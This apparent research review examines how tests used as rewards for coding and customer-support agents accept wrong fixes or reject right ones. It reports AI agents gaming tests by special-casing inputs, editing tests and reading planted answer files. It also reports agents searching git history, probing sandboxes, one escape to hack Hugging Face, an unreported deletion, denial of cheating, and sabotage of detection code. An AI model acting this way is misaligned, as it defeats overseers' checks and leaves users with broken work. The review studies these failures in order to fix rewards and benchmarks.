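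Some of the wrong patches were blatant. One Django task concerns web responses built from a `memoryview`, a Python object that gives access to raw bytes, such as binary data from a database. The correct fix returns those bytes. The attacker's patch always returned the word "memoryview", which happened to be the test's expected answer. In an Astropy task, the library was supposed to stop converting certain tables of data automatically. The attacker's patch checked which functions were currently running and skipped the conversion only if one of two named tests was among them, so the bug remained for every real user.

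A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found many more weaknesses. Rajan ran it three times with the gold patch excerpt and three times without.

| Attacker | Shown part of the gold patch | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference appears on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
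| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The comparison with the gold patch matters most in the last row, where the attacker did not know which answer to avoid. There, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the gold patch, and an audit that counted every passing patch as a hack would have wrongly included them. The attacker labelled one of the 28 a "minimal true fix". When a fix is only a line or two long, writing it may be the easiest way to pass the tests, though the attacker may also have memorised some fixes from public code.

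The rates in the third column probably overstate the problem, because a patch can differ from the gold patch and still be valid. Rajan read Claude Sonnet 4's passing patches and found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3%. Nobody read the patches from Claude Sonnet 5.5 that differed from the gold patch. The last column is stricter, since it counts only differences on cases mentioned in the issue.

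Unlike the attacker, a policy in training normally sees neither the hidden tests nor the gold patch, and nobody tells it to cheat. But it makes far more attempts, and training reinforces whichever ones pass. So these rates measure how loose the tests are for a given attacker, and a developer still has to find out how often a policy benefits from that looseness.

Public benchmark results don't settle that question. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of the gap arose because the hacked tasks were easier to pass by any means, honest or not. When Rajan pooled three attacker runs and accounted for this, only a modest effect remained.

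### How often wrong fixes earn a reward

Training data provides more direct evidence. SWE-smith released 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) used to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. It kept only trajectories whose final patch passed the tests, so the tests determined what the model learned from, much as a reward would. From these, Rajan selected one patch per task, excluding copies of the gold patch, and obtained results for 873.

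Of the 873 rewarded patches, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input. For 169 (19.4%), the difference appeared on a case that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. By this count, 6.9% of all the rewarded patches were wrong.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated the review without seeing the first verdicts. It rejected 56 of the 60 fixes that the first review had marked as wrong, plus another 32. The rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if only patches rejected by both reviewers count, and 10.5% if those rejected by either count. Both reviewers were models from the same family as those that wrote the comparison programs, and no person labelled any of the cases, so the reviewers could make the same mistakes and their agreement would not reveal it.

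Several of the wrong fixes look like ordinary incomplete work. One loaded only 400 of the 589 lexers (programs that split code into words and symbols) it was supposed to load. Others were tailored to the tests. One patch checked for the random seeds that the test used and looked up the expected answers in a table. Such tailoring is more worrying in training than an ordinary bug, because the same habit could earn rewards on many tasks. Rajan did no training runs, so the harm from training on these patches is unknown.

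Rates were lower in two other public training sets. In R2E-Gym, the first model reviewer judged 5.4% of 485 rewarded patches to be wrong. In Open-SWE-Traces, a set from Nvidia, Rajan confirmed 9 wrong fixes among 384, or 2.3%, and calls this a lower bound. Two of the nine came from tasks where the original pull request had combined the fix with unrelated work and the tests covered only that work, so a patch that ignored the issue would earn the full reward.

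Yao and colleagues found much higher figures for benchmarks. For each passing patch, their system writes new tests of requirements in the task text and keeps only the tests that the gold patch passes. A second model then confirms that the text requires the tested behaviour. The system rejected 7.6% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark whose creators wrote the tasks and tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited tests. One rejected patch came from a task that required an agent to make a compressed file smaller than another. The agent cut off the end of the file, which made it unreadable, but the patch passed the original tests because they checked only the file's length.

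Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. However, 542 of them (40%) gave a different answer from the gold patch on something the instructions require. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if two models had both called it wrong and a third, stricter review confirmed it. The two studies used different patches, so they can't be compared exactly, but their results seem to differ mainly because of how serious a deviation had to be before a fix counted as wrong. A developer who audits a reward has to set the same threshold, and on Rajan's figures that choice can change the estimated error rate by a factor of about 45.

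### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the opposite error. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they enforced details of one particular solution.
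- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked features the task text did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

A task from Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, shows how a narrow test can reject a correct solution. The agent must make Pylint produce diagrams that include type information. The developer who originally fixed the issue happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. An agent that produces correct diagrams but calls its function something else fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

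The example of wide tests comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. One of its functions finds numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*. The original pull request fixed this problem and two others, and its tests cover all three. The task text contains only one of the three issues, so agents that followed it exactly often failed.

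The 59.4% figure, about 82 tasks, applies to tasks that a strong model found hard, where unfair tests are bound to be common. If the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

Unfair tests can also reward memory. The original fixes are public, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of them or some details of the task text. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from a later release of Django. In training, such a test would reward a model that recalls the original fix but not one that works out an equally good fix.

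OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro in July. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

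The audit sorted the faults into four main categories. Overly strict tests enforce one implementation, underspecified prompts omit something that the tests require, and misleading prompts suggest the wrong behaviour. All three can make a correct or reasonable solution fail. The fourth category, low-coverage tests, lets incomplete fixes pass. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. A filter that looks for broken tasks may miss many with low coverage, because nothing seems wrong when an agent passes.

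### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough repair so far. Models compared every task's text with its tests and examined failed attempts. Then 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults the models had reported. The team repaired 391 tasks, discarded 89 and released the remaining 642.

| Fault | Likely effect | Repaired | Discarded |
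|---|---|---|---|
| Grading program or environment decides the result | Correct fixes fail | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the text omits | Correct fixes fail | 119 | 22 |
| Text contradicts the tests | Correct fixes fail | 10 | 5 |
| Text gives away the solution or the tests | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Wrong fixes pass | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | – | 15 | 6 |

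When a test required something that the instructions omitted, the engineers changed the instructions rather than the test. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. It could not read the name of one application and had to take it from the folder "Sample.app". The test required "Sample", but the instructions did not specify removing the ending, and no agent solved the task. Once the engineers added that detail, all five systems in the comparison succeeded. After each such repair, a second engineer who had not seen the task wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team accepted the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

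Some correct fixes had failed because of the grading program. In a task about configuration settings, every correct solution also has to update an example file. The hidden tests included their own changes to that file, and the old grading program stopped when the two sets of changes conflicted. This spoiled 44 runs by two models. The new program restores the file before it adds the tests.

After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and each task was solved by at least one system. This is good evidence that few of the tests still reject correct fixes. It would be stronger if the original fixes were not public, because a model may remember a detail that the task text still omits. The high score doesn't show whether the tests reject wrong fixes, because tests that accept everything would also produce one.

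The table suggests that this second problem remains. The engineers did not write new tests, so when they found that a task's tests missed part of the change, they almost always discarded the task. They acted on only 34 tasks for this reason, under 5% of the original 731, although Yao and colleagues rejected 29.2% of the passing patches they examined on the original benchmark. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to search for wrong patches that would pass the tests on 100 of the repaired tasks, and confirmed one for 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries in general but consisted of a lookup table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that was supposed to block untrusted arguments but blocked only the two in the tests.

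The repair mainly addressed false negatives, which did less harm than false positives in the experiments with planted errors.

### What maintainers reject

Code can do everything an issue asks and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests, along with 47 of the original human fixes, and decided whether they would merge each one. METR did not tell them who had written what.

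The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had originally merged all of them. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from differences in taste between reviewers. To correct for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, the models' test pass rates were 24.2 percentage points higher than their corrected merge rates and 34.9 points higher than their uncorrected ones. METR concludes that, even after the correction, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

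The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. With only four reviewers, it is hard to tell how much of that variation comes from the projects and how much from the reviewers.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not properly resolve the issue, or it had bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch solved the issue but damaged something else in the project.
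- **Code quality:** the patch worked, but it was wordy, ignored the project's conventions or had similar flaws.

The first two reasons describe the kind of false positive that Rajan looked for, which better tests could in principle have caught. Code quality became a larger part of the problem as models improved. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its merge rate was hardly higher, because many of its additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

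The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. Differences between the studies may explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that faulty tests are common. OpenAI examined tasks chosen for their difficulty, while METR's sample was small and not random. The maintainers also applied a higher standard, so they could have rejected a patch as too untidy to merge even if the test it failed was unfair.

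METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept, because the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. It suspects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and METR warns that later models might do better. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The study found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this result disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

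*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and specified what they would require before merging a solution. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores combine correctness with quality, and a solution that fails any essential requirement gets zero, so they don't show how much of the shortfall comes from quality alone. But they suggest that the problem persists in models newer than those in METR's study.

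### What more tests can repair

A test can separate a good patch from a bad one only if the two behave differently when run. The patch that always returned "memoryview" fails as soon as a test uses different bytes. After extending the search, Rajan found 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data, and for 290 of them produced a new test that the gold patch passes and the wrong fix fails.

Tests written to block known hacks can also reject correct patches. In an earlier experiment, Rajan had a model write such tests, and 61.9% of those that ran to a clear result failed on the gold patch. Adding them to a reward would have replaced false positives with false negatives. A judge model was little help in finding the bad tests. In one version of the experiment, it rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was. Even when the new tests are sound, a policy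 may find other wrong patches that pass them.

Narrow and wide tests can also be fixed, but not by adding more tests. Someone has to add the missing requirement to the task text, loosen the test or drop the task. The first two options change the task slightly. For example, if the text tells the agent to name its function `get_annotation`, the test becomes fair, but the agent no longer has to design that part of the solution.

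Other defects don't change how the program runs. In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and send every warning in the program through it. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The project's maintainer considered this a reason to reject the patch, and no test of the program's output could have detected the defect.

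Programs can check some aspects of quality without running the patched code. Lu and colleagues limit how many files and lines a patch may change. They also run the agent's own tests on the original code. These tests should fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't be testing the fix. For readability and design, they have a language model grade the patch against the maintainer's written criteria. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but in training the policy could learn to exploit the judge model's weaknesses, as policies have done in mathematics.

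Maintainability is even harder to grade, because problems appear after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. At the time of the merge, the pull requests that later needed fixes looked almost the same as the others. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that agents differ more from one another than from humans on several measures of quality and upkeep.

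A reward based on tests gives a tidy patch and an untidy one the same score, so it can't teach a model to write the tidy one. Developers could measure the difference by having someone build on the code. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* describes a controlled experiment that starts the same follow-up task from either agent-written or human-written code. A developer could use success on the follow-up task as a reward for the original patch. That would at least double the work behind each reward, and it would cover only the follow-up changes that someone thought to include.

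## Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

Tests that accept wrong fixes harm training only if agents submit such fixes. Some agents do so by accident, when an incomplete fix happens to pass. Others find a way to pass that is easier than fixing the bug. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports an extreme case from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Most cases involve only a test file or a later copy of the project's code.

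### How agents get past tests

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 kinds of reward hack in coding, from flooding a program with comments to raising a time limit so that slow code can pass. The hacks that matter most for test-based rewards fall into three groups.

| Behaviour | Example | Does the final code work? | What exposes it |
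|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the tests | Return the expected answer for exactly the inputs in the tests | No | Tests with new inputs |
| Changing the tests or the scoring environment | Rewrite a test so that it always passes, or exit with a success code before it runs | No | An untouched copy of the tests, run where the agent can't reach it |
| Retrieving the answer | Copy the fix from a later version of the project | Usually | A record of what the agent read |

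An agent that retrieves an existing fix usually submits correct code, so neither better tests nor an audit of the final patch would catch it. That may be fine for a user who wants the bug fixed, but a developer who is training a model to fix bugs gets one that is better at searching, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Agents have many more opportunities to cheat than models that only write text. A model that writes one function can special-case inputs it sees or guesses, but it cannot touch the program that grades it. An agent may be able to open the test files, edit them, replace the software that runs them, search the disk and use the network. It can also run visible tests repeatedly, so it may try several tricks in a single run and submit the one that works. Training then needs far fewer samples to find a loophole.

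Models are not very good at spotting these tricks afterwards. Deshpande and colleagues tested detectors on 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, about half of which contained no cheating. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 63% on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, but it scored 45% when given each record alone instead of alongside others. Several research groups have therefore built tasks in which cheating leaves a trace that a program can detect.

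### Tests that contradict the task

ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini introduced in 2025, consists of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds up a list of numbers, while a test expects the sum of 2 and 3 to be 6. A function that follows the instructions returns 5 and fails. Any agent that passes must have special-cased the test, changed it or otherwise departed from the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

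Newer models still cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 each cheated on between 78% and 100% of the benchmark's impossible tasks.

A pass proves that the agent violated the instructions, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. Programmers often treat a test as a more precise statement of what a client wants than the written instructions, and an agent could reasonably suspect that the instructions contain a mistake. The result is still a problem for developers whose tests contain errors, because these models will apparently write whatever code passes a faulty test. On EvilGenie, another benchmark of reward hacking, the same four models cheated on at most 2% of the tasks.

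### Answers left within reach

Roth and colleagues built their own benchmark to measure retrieval. They took 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works by typing commands, and added an `admin/` folder containing the reference solution and the tests. A monitoring program recorded any attempt to read or change those files. The researchers then varied only one instruction in the task. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent opened the `admin/` files.

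| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid vulnerabilities that allow an unintended solution | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
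| Do not read `admin/` | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second row the most realistic, since a developer who knew about a particular leak would close it. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the agents, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after it. In one run, Gemini's reasoning covered whether using the reference solution was an exploit and labeled it "valid problem-solving". Gemini then used the solution.

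Precise instructions worked better but left room for interpretation. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of `admin/`. It had already run the scripts in that folder, and reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them.

The first row probably overstates the dishonesty. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as a sign that agents should not explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. Without an added instruction, the agents were not told to stay out. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the full solution and offered to start again without it. A developer would not want to reward that run, but the agent did not deceive the user. The monitor also can't distinguish an agent that copies the answer from one that comes across it during a broad search. But it misses every hack that doesn't involve the planted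 files, so the true rate of cheating could be higher or lower than the table shows.

Agents opened the files more often on tasks that took longer to solve, but they rarely waited until they were stuck. In runs with the general warning, half of the first violations happened in the first quarter of the run. The folder was in plain view, so an agent that lists nearby files at the start would soon notice it.

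The ranking of models depends heavily on the kind of temptation. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues tested with both the planted files and ImpossibleBench, GLM-5.2 opened the files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests another kind of temptation, a misleading shortcut in the data for a machine-learning task. The shortcut raises an agent's score on the public data but not on data the agent never sees, so the gap between the two scores shows whether the agent used it.

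### Searching for answers that aren't there

Resetting a project to its state before a fix does not always remove the fix, because git, the software that stores the project's history, can keep later versions even after someone deletes every label that points to them. On SWE-bench, agents have used git commands to read the gold patch (the reference fix) this way. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied what agents do when there is no answer to find.

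Gui removed the later versions from the history, blocked the network and gave the agents read-only access. The 20 tasks came from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. Nine models attempted each task three times, and Gui sorted their suspicious commands into three levels:

- **Low severity:** the agent looks for later versions through git's ordinary commands, or tries to download the fix.
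- **High severity:** it searches git's internal storage for versions that no label points to.
- **Critical severity:** it leaves the repository and searches the rest of the disk, or probes the limits of the sandbox.

Nearly every model tried at least one of these. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so on nine of the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, and Kimi K2.7 on only one. Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged once across all 20 tasks, for looking up installed packages while repairing a build failure. Gui accepts that such a search is ordinary engineering for that task.

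One run by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on a task to fix a timing bug in Linux, shows how a search for an existing fix can escalate. The model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository at an old version and that the copy might still contain the fix. It checked the later history, looked for orphaned versions, tried to reach the project's website, and searched the disk for a second copy of the source code. When these attempts failed, it settled on a plan of its own.

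Models tended to search for the answer more on harder tasks. Gui measured difficulty by how much a task's reward varied over repeated attempts, which is high when models solve the task only some of the time. No model searched when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice or to add one missing label to an image format. Among the FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, two of the eight models other than Claude tried to search on a task whose reward had a standard deviation of 0.70, three on one at 0.80, six on one at 0.85 and seven on one at 1.03. The pattern is loose, and Gui chose all 20 tasks because they were challenging enough to provoke hacking, so these results can't be used to estimate how often models search in everyday work.

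The classification is also rather strict, since it counts listing the computer's standard code libraries as critical, although an engineer might do that for a good reason. An engineer repairing an old copy of Linux might also first check whether someone had already fixed the bug. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence than their commands. The DeepSeek model wrote that it wanted "another approach to get the answer" just before it searched for cached source code.

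### Did training teach agents to search?

Gui argues that the models learned this habit from reinforcement learning in environments that leaked the answer. This would explain why different models used similar sequences of commands, and why they kept searching after the leak was gone. Countdown-Code makes the idea plausible, because two of its models began to cheat in almost every run after reinforcement learning rewarded cheats they had seen in earlier training data.

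But Gui did not train any models, and other explanations fit the same observations. Training data includes manuals that describe git's internal storage, and it may include public discussions of how agents cheated on SWE-bench. A model trained on that text could infer that a benchmark might contain the fix, even if it had never been rewarded for finding one. All nine models had the same tools and instructions, so the differences between them probably come from training, but not necessarily from rewards for finding fixes.

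Developers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the later history left in and one with it removed, and then comparing how often each copy searches in a sealed environment. If Gui is right, only the first copy should search much more than it did before training. Developers have good reason to remove the history in any case, since an agent that finds the gold patch earns the full reward for copying it.

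### How much current models cheat

Cheating was common in early 2026. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often didn't admit it when questioned afterwards.

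The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals in a comparison by the safety company Gray Swan. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

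| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA, which reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. The differences at the top of the table are too small to mean much, but a gap between 1% and 60% is too large to be noise.

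The rate of improvement is harder to judge because the earlier figures come from different tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares two Claude models on the same test, an environment with a planted shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 34%.

Part of the improvement may come from models detecting that they are being tested. When peralice added a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

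*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2. Researchers examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and tasks, and a judge model scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found a link in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell how much to discount a low cheating rate.

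Across a benchmark of planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But peralice tried it on a programming task whose grader had an unplanted flaw. The grader measured the work done inside one function, and Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside that function. In other runs, it described its solution with numbers that didn't match its code. From what peralice saw, Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

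### When cheating spreads beyond tests

Rewarding a model for cheating may do more than waste training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told a pretrained model about several ways to hack tests, through synthetic documents or its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to hacking.

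The model learned to hack the tests, as the researchers expected. It also behaved worse on evaluations unrelated to tests, where it cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on their own project, it tried in 12% of runs to sabotage code that would help detect reward hacking. Standard safety training on chat conversations restored good behaviour in chat, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

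One remedy was to tell the model in its training instructions that hacking the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, probably works because hacking with permission doesn't train the model to disobey. It doesn't fix the reward, which the model can still earn without writing working code. Preventing the hacks altogether also worked, as did safety training on a wider range of situations.

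The study shows that this can happen, but not how often, because the researchers picked vulnerable environments and supplied the knowledge of how to exploit them. Supplying that knowledge is now less of a limitation, because newer models can learn it from public writing about reward hacking. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study that also found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from the same company.

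Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no submissions to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

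When developers train agents in teams, an agent that can read another agent's rejected cheat may copy it before the training update makes that cheat less likely.

### Why a low cheating rate can hide a bad reward

A model's cheating rate, or how often it tries to cheat, depends as much on the model as on the tests. Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula separates these two influences. Suppose a grading program accepts every run in which the agent rewrites the tests, and the developer samples 256 runs per training step. A policy that rewrites the tests in 0.8% of runs receives about two false rewards per step, while one that rewrites them in 62.8% receives about 161. The grading program is equally faulty in both cases, but a developer who tried it on the first policy might see no cheating in a sample of 50 runs.

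Even a rate this low may cause trouble later, since the two models that learned to cheat in Countdown-Code also started with cheating rates close to zero. The risk is greatest on hard tasks, where a cheat may be the only accepted output in its group and so get an especially large advantage.

Developers learn more about a verifier from a model that is trying to beat it, because a model that never looks for shortcuts won't expose the faults that allow them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three frontier models, told to look for shortcuts but not shown the verifiers' code, found a way to pass 409 of 1,860 terminal tasks (22%) without solving them.

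## Customer support

A customer support agent, like a coding agent, uses tools and leaves a result that a program can inspect. When it cancels a flight or issues a refund, the company's database records the change. But the agent also talks to the customer, and the database records little of what it tells them.

### One refund request

Suppose an airline allows refunds in four cases: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. A customer with an insured economy ticket writes that she is ill and wants her $420 back. The agent cancels the booking, refunds the money and tells her so.

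| Question | What a program can check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final record right? | The booking's status, the amount and the card | Very little |
| Did the company rules allow the refund? | Booking time, ticket class and insurance | Her reason for cancelling, which appears only in her messages |
| Did the agent tell the truth? | Claims that match a field in the database | A rule explained wrongly, or a misleading hint |
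| Did she understand? | Nothing directly | She may expect the money tomorrow when it takes two weeks |
| Did the agent solve the right problem? | Nothing directly | She might have preferred to fly a month later, had the agent mentioned it |

In a benchmark, developers can answer the first two questions completely with a program. The benchmark's author invents the customer, so he or she knows why the customer is cancelling and can write the correct final record into an answer key, which a real airline doesn't have.

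### How tau-bench scores an agent

The AI company Sierra released tau-bench, the best-known customer support benchmark, in June 2024. The agent receives the company's written rules, along with tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about what to ask for and what to accept. The original version has 50 airline tasks and about 115 online shopping tasks.

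*Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes the scoring rule. The agent succeeds only if the final database is identical to the one in the answer key and its messages contain every piece of information that the task requires. A program checks the messages by searching for exact strings. The reward is therefore a product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

$$R = R_{\text{database}} \times R_{\text{text}}$$

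If the task requires no particular information, the second factor is always 1. If the agent should also refuse the request, the correct final database is unchanged, so an agent can earn the full reward by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent returning immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6.0% on the shop tasks. GPT-4o scored only about 35% on the airline tasks when tau-bench came out.

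Under this reward, an agent that refuses without looking up the booking earns as much as one that checks it first. Training is likelier to cause harm this way than by making the policy silent, because silence earns nothing on the other 31 airline tasks. The text check rewards the required strings but doesn't penalize extra ones, so an agent that simply output all the data scored 40% and 9.6%.

### Corrections and newer versions

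Many of the original answer keys were also wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some keys required the agent to cancel flights that the rules forbid cancelling, and some tasks involved changes to dates already past. Sierra included corrections from Amazon and Anthropic in its third version, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*.

The second version added technical support for a phone company, where the customer also has tools and must carry out some of the steps (*MUA-RL*, 2025). The third added a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. When the third version was released, GPT-5.2 had the best score on the banking tasks, about 25%, and giving models the exact documents they needed raised the best score only to 40%. The top three models in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* now score between 50% and 52%. Sierra still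 measures success on these tasks by the final state of the database and does not grade the conversation.

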